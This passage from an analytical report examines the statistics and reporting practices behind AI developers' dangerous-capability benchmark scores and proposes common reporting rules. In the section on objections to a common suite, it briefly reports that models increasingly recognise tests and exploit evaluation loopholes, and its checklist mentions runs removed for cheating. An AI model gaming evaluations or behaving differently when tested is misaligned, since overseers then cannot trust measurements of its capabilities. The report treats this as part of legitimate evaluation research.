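| ProtocolQA | Grok 4.5, 87.0%; Grok 4.6, 79.6% | 7.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
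| ProtocolQA | Grok 4.5, 87.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 43.5% | 43.5 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9%; GPT-5.2, 80.0% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Two equally capable models would have scores at least as far apart as those of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 about 44% of the time, so that gap is weak evidence that Opus 5 is better at virology. The apparent decline from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 on ProtocolQA could also be due to chance.

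Grok 4.6's lead over Opus 5 on the VCT is unlikely to be due to chance, since two equally capable models would show a gap that large less than 3% of the time. But differences in how the two companies run the VCT could still explain the lead, because a significance test can't distinguish a better model from an easier version of the benchmark. The same is true of the much larger ProtocolQA gap between Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

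xAI does not state how many VCT questions it used, but its scores offer a clue. They match 211 and 217 correct answers out of 322. If xAI ran the test once per model, no whole numbers of correct answers would produce both scores on the 101 text-only questions, the 221 with images or OpenAI's set of 350. The full test therefore fits best, though averages over several runs could produce the same percentages. If Anthropic used only the 221 questions with images, Grok 4.6's lead would fall to 2.0 standard errors. Anthropic's practice of reporting its highest score across snapshots adds a small upward bias that the formulas do not cover.

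Miller's method also shows how large a difference in ability must be for a test to detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The table lists these differences. The last column follows one of Miller's examples, in which the tester compares the models question by question. It assumes that the choice of questions is the only source of randomness and that the models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5.

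| Test | Items | Standard error near 50% | Detectable gap from overall scores | Detectable gap from question-by-question comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points | 8.9 points | 4.2 points |
| VCT | 322 | 2.8 points | 11.0 points | 5.2 points |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 4.8 points | 19.1 points | 9.0 points |
| Cybench | 40 | 7.9 points | 31.3 points | 14.8 points |

Detecting a three-point difference would take 969 questions even under the favourable conditions in the last column, and Miller suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. None of the tests in the table is that long.

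### Comparing models question by question

When two models answer the same questions, both tend to do well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones. A paired comparison makes use of this by taking the difference between the models on each question before averaging. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, contributes a difference of zero, so a lucky selection of easy questions does not favour either model. If ρ is the correlation between the models' scores on individual questions, then:

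SE of the paired gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

For right-or-wrong questions, the standard error depends mainly on how many questions only one of the models gets right. Opus 5's VCT score corresponds to about 190 correct answers and Mythos 5's to about 180. Those totals could arise in several ways:

| Questions only Opus 5 got right | Questions only Mythos 5 got right | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
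|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 74 | 3.9 points | 0.8 |
| 55 | 45 | 3.1 points | 1.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 points | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 point | 3.2 |

The top row shows what two unrelated sets of answers would produce. Models from the same company probably agree more often than that, so the true standard error is likely smaller than 3.9 points. Readers can't tell how much smaller, and have to use the less precise unpaired formula, because Anthropic publishes only the overall scores and not the results for individual questions.

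OpenAI's April 2026 card is a rare exception because it lists which of its 15 simulated networks each model passed. GPT-5.5 passed all 11 that GPT-5.4 passed, plus three more. The difference between 14 and 11 out of 15 is 1.5 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, and 1.9 with the paired formula. An exact calculation is better when the results differ on so few networks. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that passed each of those three networks. The same model would pass all three a quarter of the time, so the improvement could still be luck.

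Zhang and colleagues' original Cybench results for eight models are also public for each task. They show that models can be strong on different tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest average score of the eight, but Claude 3 Opus did better on Missing Bits, a cryptography task.

Biology testers have a good reason to withhold results on individual questions. In its principles for model assessment, SecureBio says it reports only summary statistics so that developers cannot "pinpoint and optimize on specific tasks". But a paired error requires only one extra number, such as the correlation between two models' answers. SecureBio runs several companies' models on the same questions, so it could publish that number without revealing how any model did on a particular question.

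### Related questions

The basic formula treats every question as independent. Questions about the same document, protocol or piece of software often overlap, so a model that answers one correctly may do well on the others. If questions come in groups of m and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the basic formula gives.

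OpenAI says the 156 questions in its TroubleshootingBench come from 52 protocols, with three questions each. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 48.0% has a standard error of 4.0 points if answers to questions from the same protocol are uncorrelated, 5.7 if their correlation (ρ) is 0.5, and 6.9 if it is 1. Sol's lead over the experts' 36.4% is therefore between 1.7 and 2.9 standard errors. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the experts' score, which comes from only 12 people.

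Larger groups of related questions can increase the standard error much more. OpenAI's DNA design test uses 50 prompts for each of 11 proteins. A correlation of only 0.1 between scores on prompts for the same protein would make the standard error 2.4 times as large as the basic formula gives. Miller found a threefold difference when testing Anthropic models on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The VCT may have a milder version of this problem, since many of its contributors wrote several questions.

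Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used public results from 129 coding systems to measure how much SWE-bench Verified scores depend on which tasks are chosen. Scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks typically varied by 7.1 points from one selection to another. When all 40 tasks came from two software projects, the variation rose to 9.0 points, making the scores about as precise as those from 26 randomly chosen tasks.

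A tester with only a few groups cannot reliably estimate this extra error from the test results alone. Qiu tried a common method that repeatedly resamples whole groups, in this case projects. With tasks from two projects, the method's 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one project they never did, because there was no other project to resample.

Qiu instead estimated the variation between projects from ten earlier systems' results and used it to widen the intervals for new systems. The widened intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. A similar correction on a set of mathematics questions worked for pass@1 but not for pass@16, where the intervals contained the true score as little as 76% of the time. Developers that report pass@12 therefore cannot assume that the same correction would work.

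### Tiny tests and perfect scores

RE-Bench has only seven tasks, and Google DeepMind ran five. If a model's normalised scores on the seven tasks were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the average would be 0.59, with a standard error of 0.16. Because seven scores give only a rough estimate of how much tasks vary, the 95% interval should use a multiplier of 2.45 instead of 1.96, which gives a range of 0.20 to 0.98. The average is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on other research tasks. Google's 24 runs per task make each task's score more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few tasks.

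The basic formula fails when a model gets everything right. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, so p is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a model with a 90% success rate on tasks of this kind would still solve 35 out of 35 about 2.5% of the time. A better method, the Wilson interval, puts the model's success rate between 90% and 100%. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 attempts, which shows that it solves these 35 tasks very reliably, but the sample is still only 35 tasks.

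Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the usual formula for error bars on small tests. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With few results, the curve can be a poor approximation. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time on tests of 100 questions, and were less reliable on smaller tests.

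GPT-5.5 scored 14 out of 15 on the simulated networks. The usual formula gives an interval from 81% to 106% for that score, while the Wilson interval runs from 70% to 99%. For Grok 4.5's 94 correct answers out of 108 on ProtocolQA, the two methods differ much less, giving 81% to 93% and 79% to 92%. Using the Wilson interval therefore matters most for small cyber and research tests and would hardly change the VCT comparisons.

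Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible success rates and update it with the results. These methods can give the probability that one model is better than another. If every success rate is equally plausible at the start, Opus 5's 59% and Mythos 5's 56% on the VCT imply a probability of about 78% that Opus 5 is better. The starting assumption can affect the answer, but when Bowyer and colleagues tested several mismatched assumptions, their intervals were generally still at least as accurate as the usual ones.

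Miller uses the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula based on it works for large tests, so the two papers differ less than their titles suggest. But Bowyer and colleagues see no clear size at which the formula becomes safe. They prefer methods that work for both large and small tests, since these are just as easy to use.

### Which cards give error ranges

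An error range is hard to interpret unless the publisher explains what it covers. Under a checklist for research papers, reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), researchers should name the sources of variation and state whether they report a standard deviation or a standard error. System cards and testing reports often omit both details.

| Publisher | Result | Error range | What it appears to cover |
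|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 on the VCT | ± 0.3% | Variation between runs |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol on the VCT | None in the public summary | — |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 on the VCT | None in the text | — |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 on RNA design | Spread of eight attempts | Variation between runs |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 on the VCT and ProtocolQA | None | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 on biology tests | None in the text | — |
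| AISI, in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card | GPT-5.5 on expert hacking tasks | ± 11.6 points | Variation between tasks |

Where these publishers give ranges for biology tests, the ranges don't account for the choice of questions, which is probably the larger source of error. In Anthropic's RNA test, for example, each model makes eight attempts to analyse one dataset and design new sequences from it. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's design scores varied less than Mythos 5's. That is useful evidence of consistency on this dataset, but even 100 attempts would not show how either model would do on another. Miller wrote the guide to error bars while at Anthropic, but the company has not applied the guide's main recommendations to these biology results.

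OpenAI sometimes mentions statistical significance without giving the evidence. Its April card describes most of GPT-5.5's declines on safety tests as "not statistically significant" but does not give the number of prompts or the method. On prompts about extremism, for example, the share of safe responses fell from 100% for GPT-5.4 to 92.5% for GPT-5.5. That drop could easily be chance if each model was tested on 40 prompts, but not if each was tested on 400.

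### Whether a fixed test has sampling error

Benchmark developers do not draw their questions at random from all possible questions. SecureBio, for example, chose its 322 questions deliberately, and every model gets the same ones. One could therefore treat the questions as the whole test rather than a sample. There would then be no sampling error to calculate, and a model's average over many runs would be its score.

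Only variation between runs matters for claims about the test itself, such as whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed Anthropic's threshold on the 45 tasks in the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified. The choice of tasks also matters when judging whether the model can do long software tasks in general. It could add a standard error of up to 3.4 tasks, much more than the 0.8 tasks by which Sonnet missed the threshold.

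SecureBio's VCT scores can also be read as a result on these particular questions or as evidence about virology troubleshooting in general. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.5%, 1.5 points more than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. If Sol's runs varied as little as GPT-5.5's, the gap would be about 3.5 standard errors, and Sol would almost certainly be better on these questions. For virology troubleshooting in general, the gap is only 0.4 standard errors in an unpaired comparison.

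If a developer runs a random selection of questions from a fixed test, the standard error for estimating the full-test score is the usual standard error multiplied by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of questions used and N is the number in the full test. Anthropic reported a score of 0.79 for Opus 4.5 on 37 of Cybench's 40 tasks. If those 37 were a random selection, the standard error would be about 1.8 percentage points as an estimate of the full score, compared with 6.7 as an estimate of general ability. But Anthropic left out tasks that were difficult to run, and those may not be typical.

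Miller answers the objection by treating the test's questions as a sample from a much larger, hypothetical "super-population" of questions. This fits the way developers use the scores, which is to judge whether a model could help with problems in a real laboratory or network, not just with the ones on the test. For that purpose, the choice of questions has to count as a source of uncertainty.

The objection does show that the formula can understate the error. Jo and Wilson accept that a benchmark's questions can be treated as a sample from a wider set of tasks. But test writers usually word each question in only one way, so the formula leaves out the effect of wording. They may also favour certain topics or leave some out. A standard error based on the number of questions is therefore best read as a minimum.

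## Proposals for a common test suite and common reporting rules

Developers could make their scores easier to compare by running the same tests, following the same procedure, or publishing the same details about how they ran the tests. Doing only one of these is often not enough. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all run the VCT, but readers still can't rank their models on it because the procedures and published details differ.

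### Running the same tests

The Frontier Model Forum has come closest to giving leading developers a common test of dangerous capabilities, by helping to fund and distribute the VCT. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists the test among projects that received more than $10 million through the Forum's partnership with the AI Safety Fund. But the Forum has not expanded this into a full suite. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes developers as using different methods, depending on their resources, the capabilities they expect and their deployment plans.

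MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a common suite called AILuminate, which sends each chatbot the same hidden prompts and marks the answers with the same grading system. MLCommons also releases a separate set of practice prompts. However, AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers, so a model with extensive knowledge of viruses could do well if it reliably refused to discuss them. AILuminate therefore can't replace capability tests such as the VCT or Cybench.

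The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a more general programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside groups supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs every model on the same data with the same metrics. According to its *AITE Overview*, NIST posts the results of all submitted systems, so a developer can't withhold a bad score after the test. The first three tasks involve controlling quantum dots, checking images of genetic variants and recognising public safety events. None of them measures a dangerous capability. Participation is voluntary, and the public list of models so far contains only an example entry.

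### Following the same procedure

Government institutes have worked more on testing procedures than on a fixed test suite. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU and Japan. Its members have held three joint testing exercises to learn how to run tests the same way. One examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

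UK AISI says the third exercise aims to build common practices for testing agents. The list of participants doesn't include the US, although most of the companies whose cards use the shared benchmarks are American.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Under this guidance, scoring rules, rubrics and graders should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability.

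This distinction applies to the unexplained gap on open-ended ProtocolQA. Under the guidance, OpenAI and xAI could use different prompts and reasoning settings but would have to grade the answers the same way.

Under the guidance, testers who repeatedly adjust a prompt to raise the score should also choose the prompt on one part of a benchmark and report the score on another, typically 20–30% of the items. This prevents a prompt tuned to particular questions from inflating the result, but it makes small tests much less precise. On the VCT, it would leave 64 to 97 questions, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of five or six points instead of 2.8. On Cybench, it would leave only eight to 12 tasks. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can reserve a smaller share for tuning.

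The document does not cover tests of agents, so it leaves out most of the hacking and programming benchmarks in developers' system cards. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

NIST had already published a longer draft on benchmark testing in January 2026. It covers agents as well as language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar goal, and the planned work in its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* includes "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements".

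*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and the public evidence on ten leading models. It found no single safety-testing protocol that covered several kinds of risk and that developers applied consistently to those models.

### Publishing the same details

A disclosure rule lets developers choose their tests and methods, as long as they describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed proposal for biology and chemistry. The group includes staff from METR, SecureBio and the research organisation GovAI, and it consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

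STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that a test is relevant to
- how its builders wrote and marked it
- how the developer elicited the model's performance
- the model's results
- the human or other baseline
- how the developer interpreted the results.

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a stricter standard for a full point. To meet the minimum for the number of questions, a developer must report how many the model answered. If the developer left some out, full credit also requires reporting the size of the original test and how the questions were selected. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra meets the minimum on the VCT by reporting 322 questions, while Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and xAI's cards for Grok do not because they give no number.

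The information has to be in the card itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the card.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in its summary, 16 were at least partly met by one or more cards, including eight that at least one card fully met. No card met the other seven. For example, none included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a description of the results that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

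Google gave confidence intervals for its VCT scores but no human baseline, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. Developers could therefore improve their cards considerably just by copying each other's best practices.

STREAM requires developers to state the answer format, which can change scores substantially. In the o3 card, OpenAI used a version of the VCT with one correct option per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested them on the multiple-response version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point difference that did not appear in the easier format. The change of format also lowered o3's score by 15 points, although the question sets differed slightly. That drop is about as large as the 13.5-point gap between Grok 4.5 and SecureBio's result for GPT-5.5, so an easier format alone could explain xAI's high VCT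 scores.

STREAM measures how well a system card reports its tests, not how good the tests are. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a card can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed. Two cards could both get full marks and still contain scores that can't be compared, though readers would be able to see why from the details reported.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) takes another approach by collecting results that are already public. Its database contains about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Each result has a path that identifies the benchmark, subset and scoring rule, so scores from different subsets of the same test stay separate.

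The database shows four signals about a result: whether it includes enough settings to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported it, and whether scores from different setups or testers agree. Readers see a warning under the last signal when two scores for the same model differ by more than 5%.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of benchmark results were missing at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, such as the limit on answer length. When a developer and an outside group had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outside group reported 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developer reported none.

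Of the 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the threshold. But 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so the database could not check them for disagreement. For example, if xAI were the only organisation to publish a score for Grok 4.5 on ProtocolQA, the warning would not appear, however unusual xAI's method was.

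The threshold is also the same for tests of every size. On Cybench, o1-preview's scores of 10% and 20% would trigger the warning, although chance could explain the difference. Two testers with very different methods would get no warning if their scores happened to match.

### What laws and bills require

The EU has the most detailed rules on testing. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

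An appendix to the Code's safety chapter sets standards for model evaluations, including reproducibility. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes the appendix's requirement for "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", which must match the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. This requirement should make it harder for companies to underestimate their models, but it could also make scores less comparable because the best setup differs between models.

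The Code may also give comparisons between models legal consequences. It generally requires outside evaluators, but a developer can claim an exemption if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this judgement depends partly on whether the models perform similarly on benchmarks. A company could therefore avoid outside testing by using a comparison that its own test conditions had distorted.

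California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on leading AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't prescribe a benchmark or a list of test settings. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the US and abroad.

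In Congress, several proposals from late 2026 would give the federal government a larger role. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework that looks to federal testing, as reported in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) followed in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the resulting draft with two other bills:

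| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force, voluntary | Strong elicitation, reproducible tests, outside evaluators with exemptions |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Published summaries of risk assessments and results |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Federal evaluations and approval before release |
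| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal evaluations, with government evaluators inside companies |

All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could establish common tests, but none is law. The White House may change practice sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If each company hires a different auditor with different methods, the audits will produce more independent evidence but won't make the scores comparable.

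### Putting different tests on one scale

Statistical linking makes it possible to compare models that have not all taken the same tests. It uses the overlaps between tests to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index that Anthropic adapted for its own use.

The usual formula comes from item response theory. It gives the probability P that a model answers an item correctly:

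P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. For multiple-choice questions, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) adds a minimum probability of 1/k, where k is the number of options, because a model can guess.

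The same formula can describe whole tests if P is the score and b is the test's difficulty. In this invented example, Models A and B have taken different tests, but Model C has taken both:

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | — |
| Model B | — | 80% |
| Model C | 40% | 70% |

If a is 1 for both tests, the formula becomes ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b. The scale has no natural zero, so C's ability can be set at 0. C's scores then give Test X a difficulty of 0.405 and Test Y a difficulty of −0.847. A's ability is 0.405 + 0.405 = 0.81, and B's is 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.54. A ranks above B despite its lower raw score because it took a harder test. The formula predicts that A would score 84% on Test Y.

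The ranking depends on four scores, each with some chance error. If both tests have 100 questions and the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 0.44, which is larger than the gap itself, 0.27. Linking can therefore put models on one scale without showing convincingly which is better.

Differences in test conditions cause a more serious problem. Suppose A took an easier version of Test X than C did and would have scored only 50% on C's version. A's ability would then be 0.41, and B would rank first. Readers could not detect the mistake from the table, because the formula counts the effect of the easier version as ability.

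An error in the score of the model that links the tests also distorts the estimates for other models. If a poor harness lowered C's score on Test Y from 80% to 70%, Test Y would seem harder than it is, and the estimated ability of every model linked to the scale only through Test Y would be too high by 0.54. B would appear more able than C when the two are actually level.

One remedy is to treat each set of conditions as a separate test, so that xAI's and OpenAI's versions of ProtocolQA each have their own difficulty level. Linking the two versions then requires other results, ideally from a model tested on both. The ProtocolQA scores discussed earlier include no such model, so linking can't establish how much of the gap between Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that test comes from the different conditions.

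Existing indices handle differences in test conditions more simply. When a model has several scores on a benchmark, the Epoch index uses the highest, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). *Messier* (2026), a collection of results for AI agents, keeps the results from each model's most successful harness. Using the best result reduces the penalty for a poor setup, but it favours models that more people have tested, just as reporting the highest score across snapshots favours a company that tests more of them.

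Linking also has to work when tests go out of use. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) first fits a set of "anchor" benchmarks that connect older and newer models, leaving out any that no longer separate recent models. It then keeps the anchors fixed so new benchmarks with few results can't distort the whole scale.

Even a good scale can be hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the Epoch index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to anything outside the tests, such as the time a task takes a person. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) makes its scale easier to interpret by defining a task's difficulty as the ability level at which an agent passes half the time. But a general index could rank two models equally when one is better at virology and the other at hacking. For dangerous capabilities, each field would need its own scale, and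 there may be too few overlapping tests to build one.

### Objections to a common suite

A well-known test tends to leak and become a target for training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, and models may soon reach its maximum score. In one study cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. A suite that changed only every few years would therefore lose much of its value between updates.

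Supporters can reply that the organisers could keep some questions secret and regularly replace others. FutureHouse kept some LAB-Bench questions private to detect leaks, but a small test can detect only large leaks. If SecureBio published 80% of the VCT and kept 64 questions secret, the gap between a model's scores on the two parts would have a standard error of about seven points. New questions may also be harder than the ones they replace, so the organisers would need to keep some old questions in each edition, or test older models on the new ones, and link the editions statistically.

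Models may also recognise familiar tests more easily. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. New questions help less with this problem, because a model could recognise a test by its style without having seen the questions. In their guidance, the institutes recommend reporting signs that a model recognised it was being tested, but warn that a model may recognise this without mentioning it.

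A common suite that tests knowledge of dangerous biology probably can't be open, because the questions can't be public, but companies can share a restricted one, as they do with the VCT. Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold hazardous data. The network's members have not agreed on what to publish and what to withhold, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

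A trusted body could run the restricted tests, as SecureBio already does for some models. This would keep the questions from developers. The body would need access to model versions that do not refuse requests, and any error in its harness would affect every company's results. Outside testers also have a reason not to standardise everything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes assessors who choose their own methods to check a developer's safety claims, which a fixed suite could not do.

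An official suite might also discourage companies from running better tests of their own. If passing it satisfied a regulator, a company would have less reason to pay for expert trials or build something like OpenAI's Bio-Probe. The risk seems smaller if the suite is short and regulators treat it as a minimum. A company can run both kinds of test, as Anthropic does by using Cybench for comparison and harder custom tests for judging risk. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) also points away from a single suite, because it proposes a method for designing assessments to suit each organisation's needs.

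The objection that fixed test conditions understate what some models can do is the easiest to answer, because a developer can report two scores, one from a standard harness with standard limits and one from its own best setup. Terminal-Bench already has such pairs for some models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions, and the best-setup score is more useful for deciding whether a model crosses a danger threshold. Running both costs more, which matters most for long cyber and research tasks.

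### The facts a card needs beside each score

A common suite would take years of negotiation, but developers could publish the conditions of their existing tests in their next system cards. The following list is the minimum information needed to judge whether two scores are comparable. STREAM already covers most of these items for biology and chemistry, and the same items would work for cyber and coding tests.

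| Fact | What the developer should state | A case in which it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Benchmark version, number of items run, size of the full test and how any subset was chosen | Two dropped tasks may explain up to five points of Claude Opus 4.5's rise on Cybench |
| Format and marking | Answer format, rule for credit and grader | o3 scored 59% or 44% on the VCT, depending on the format |
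| Model version | Snapshot, trained refusals or helpful-only, and number of versions tested | The highest score from several equally good snapshots is biased upwards |
| Refusals | Filters in use, refusal rate and how refusals count | GPT-5.4 scored 65% or 83.8% on tacit knowledge |
| Setup | Prompt, harness, tools and internet access | Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% or 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro, depending on its access to published fixes |
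| Limits | Reasoning effort, tokens, time and computing resources | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% or 65.4% on Terminal-Bench, depending on effort |
| Attempts | Attempts per item, value of k and any selection rule | GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% or 90.5% on AISI's expert tasks |
| Uncertainty | Standard error and the sources of variation it covers | SecureBio's ± 0.3% leaves out the choice of questions |
| Exclusions | Items or runs removed afterwards, including for cheating | Two refused tasks changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on xAI's engineering test by almost four points |
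| Origin | Who ran the test and when, or where the score was copied from | Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's CyberGym score from 67% to 74% |
| Anchor | Score of an agreed older model under the same conditions | No common model links xAI's and OpenAI's ProtocolQA scores |

Reporting rules should first cover the test items, format and number of attempts, because these take only a sentence to state and can change a score by more than ten points. The basic settings that Reuel and colleagues looked for, such as answer length and output randomness, help others repeat a test but would not have explained the largest gaps between companies' scores.

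Developers can report all of these facts without publishing hazardous questions. A developer that wants to keep its prompt or harness secret for commercial reasons could instead publish a statement from an outside body, as under STREAM.

The anchor is the only item that would require much additional testing. An open-weight model would work well as the anchor because every company could run the same version and no developer could withdraw it. Suppose such a model scored 30% on ProtocolQA under OpenAI's conditions and 70% under xAI's. With a = 1, the linking formula would convert GPT-5.6 Sol's 43.5% to about 81% under xAI's conditions, and Sol's gap to Grok 4.5 would shrink from 43.5 points to about six.

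This calculation assumes that the change in conditions helps both models equally. Companies could check this by testing two or three anchors of different strengths from different developers. If the anchors' scores shifted by similar amounts on the linked scale, readers could convert one company's results into the other's with some confidence. If the shifts varied widely, no single conversion would work, and someone would have to test both companies' models under the same conditions.
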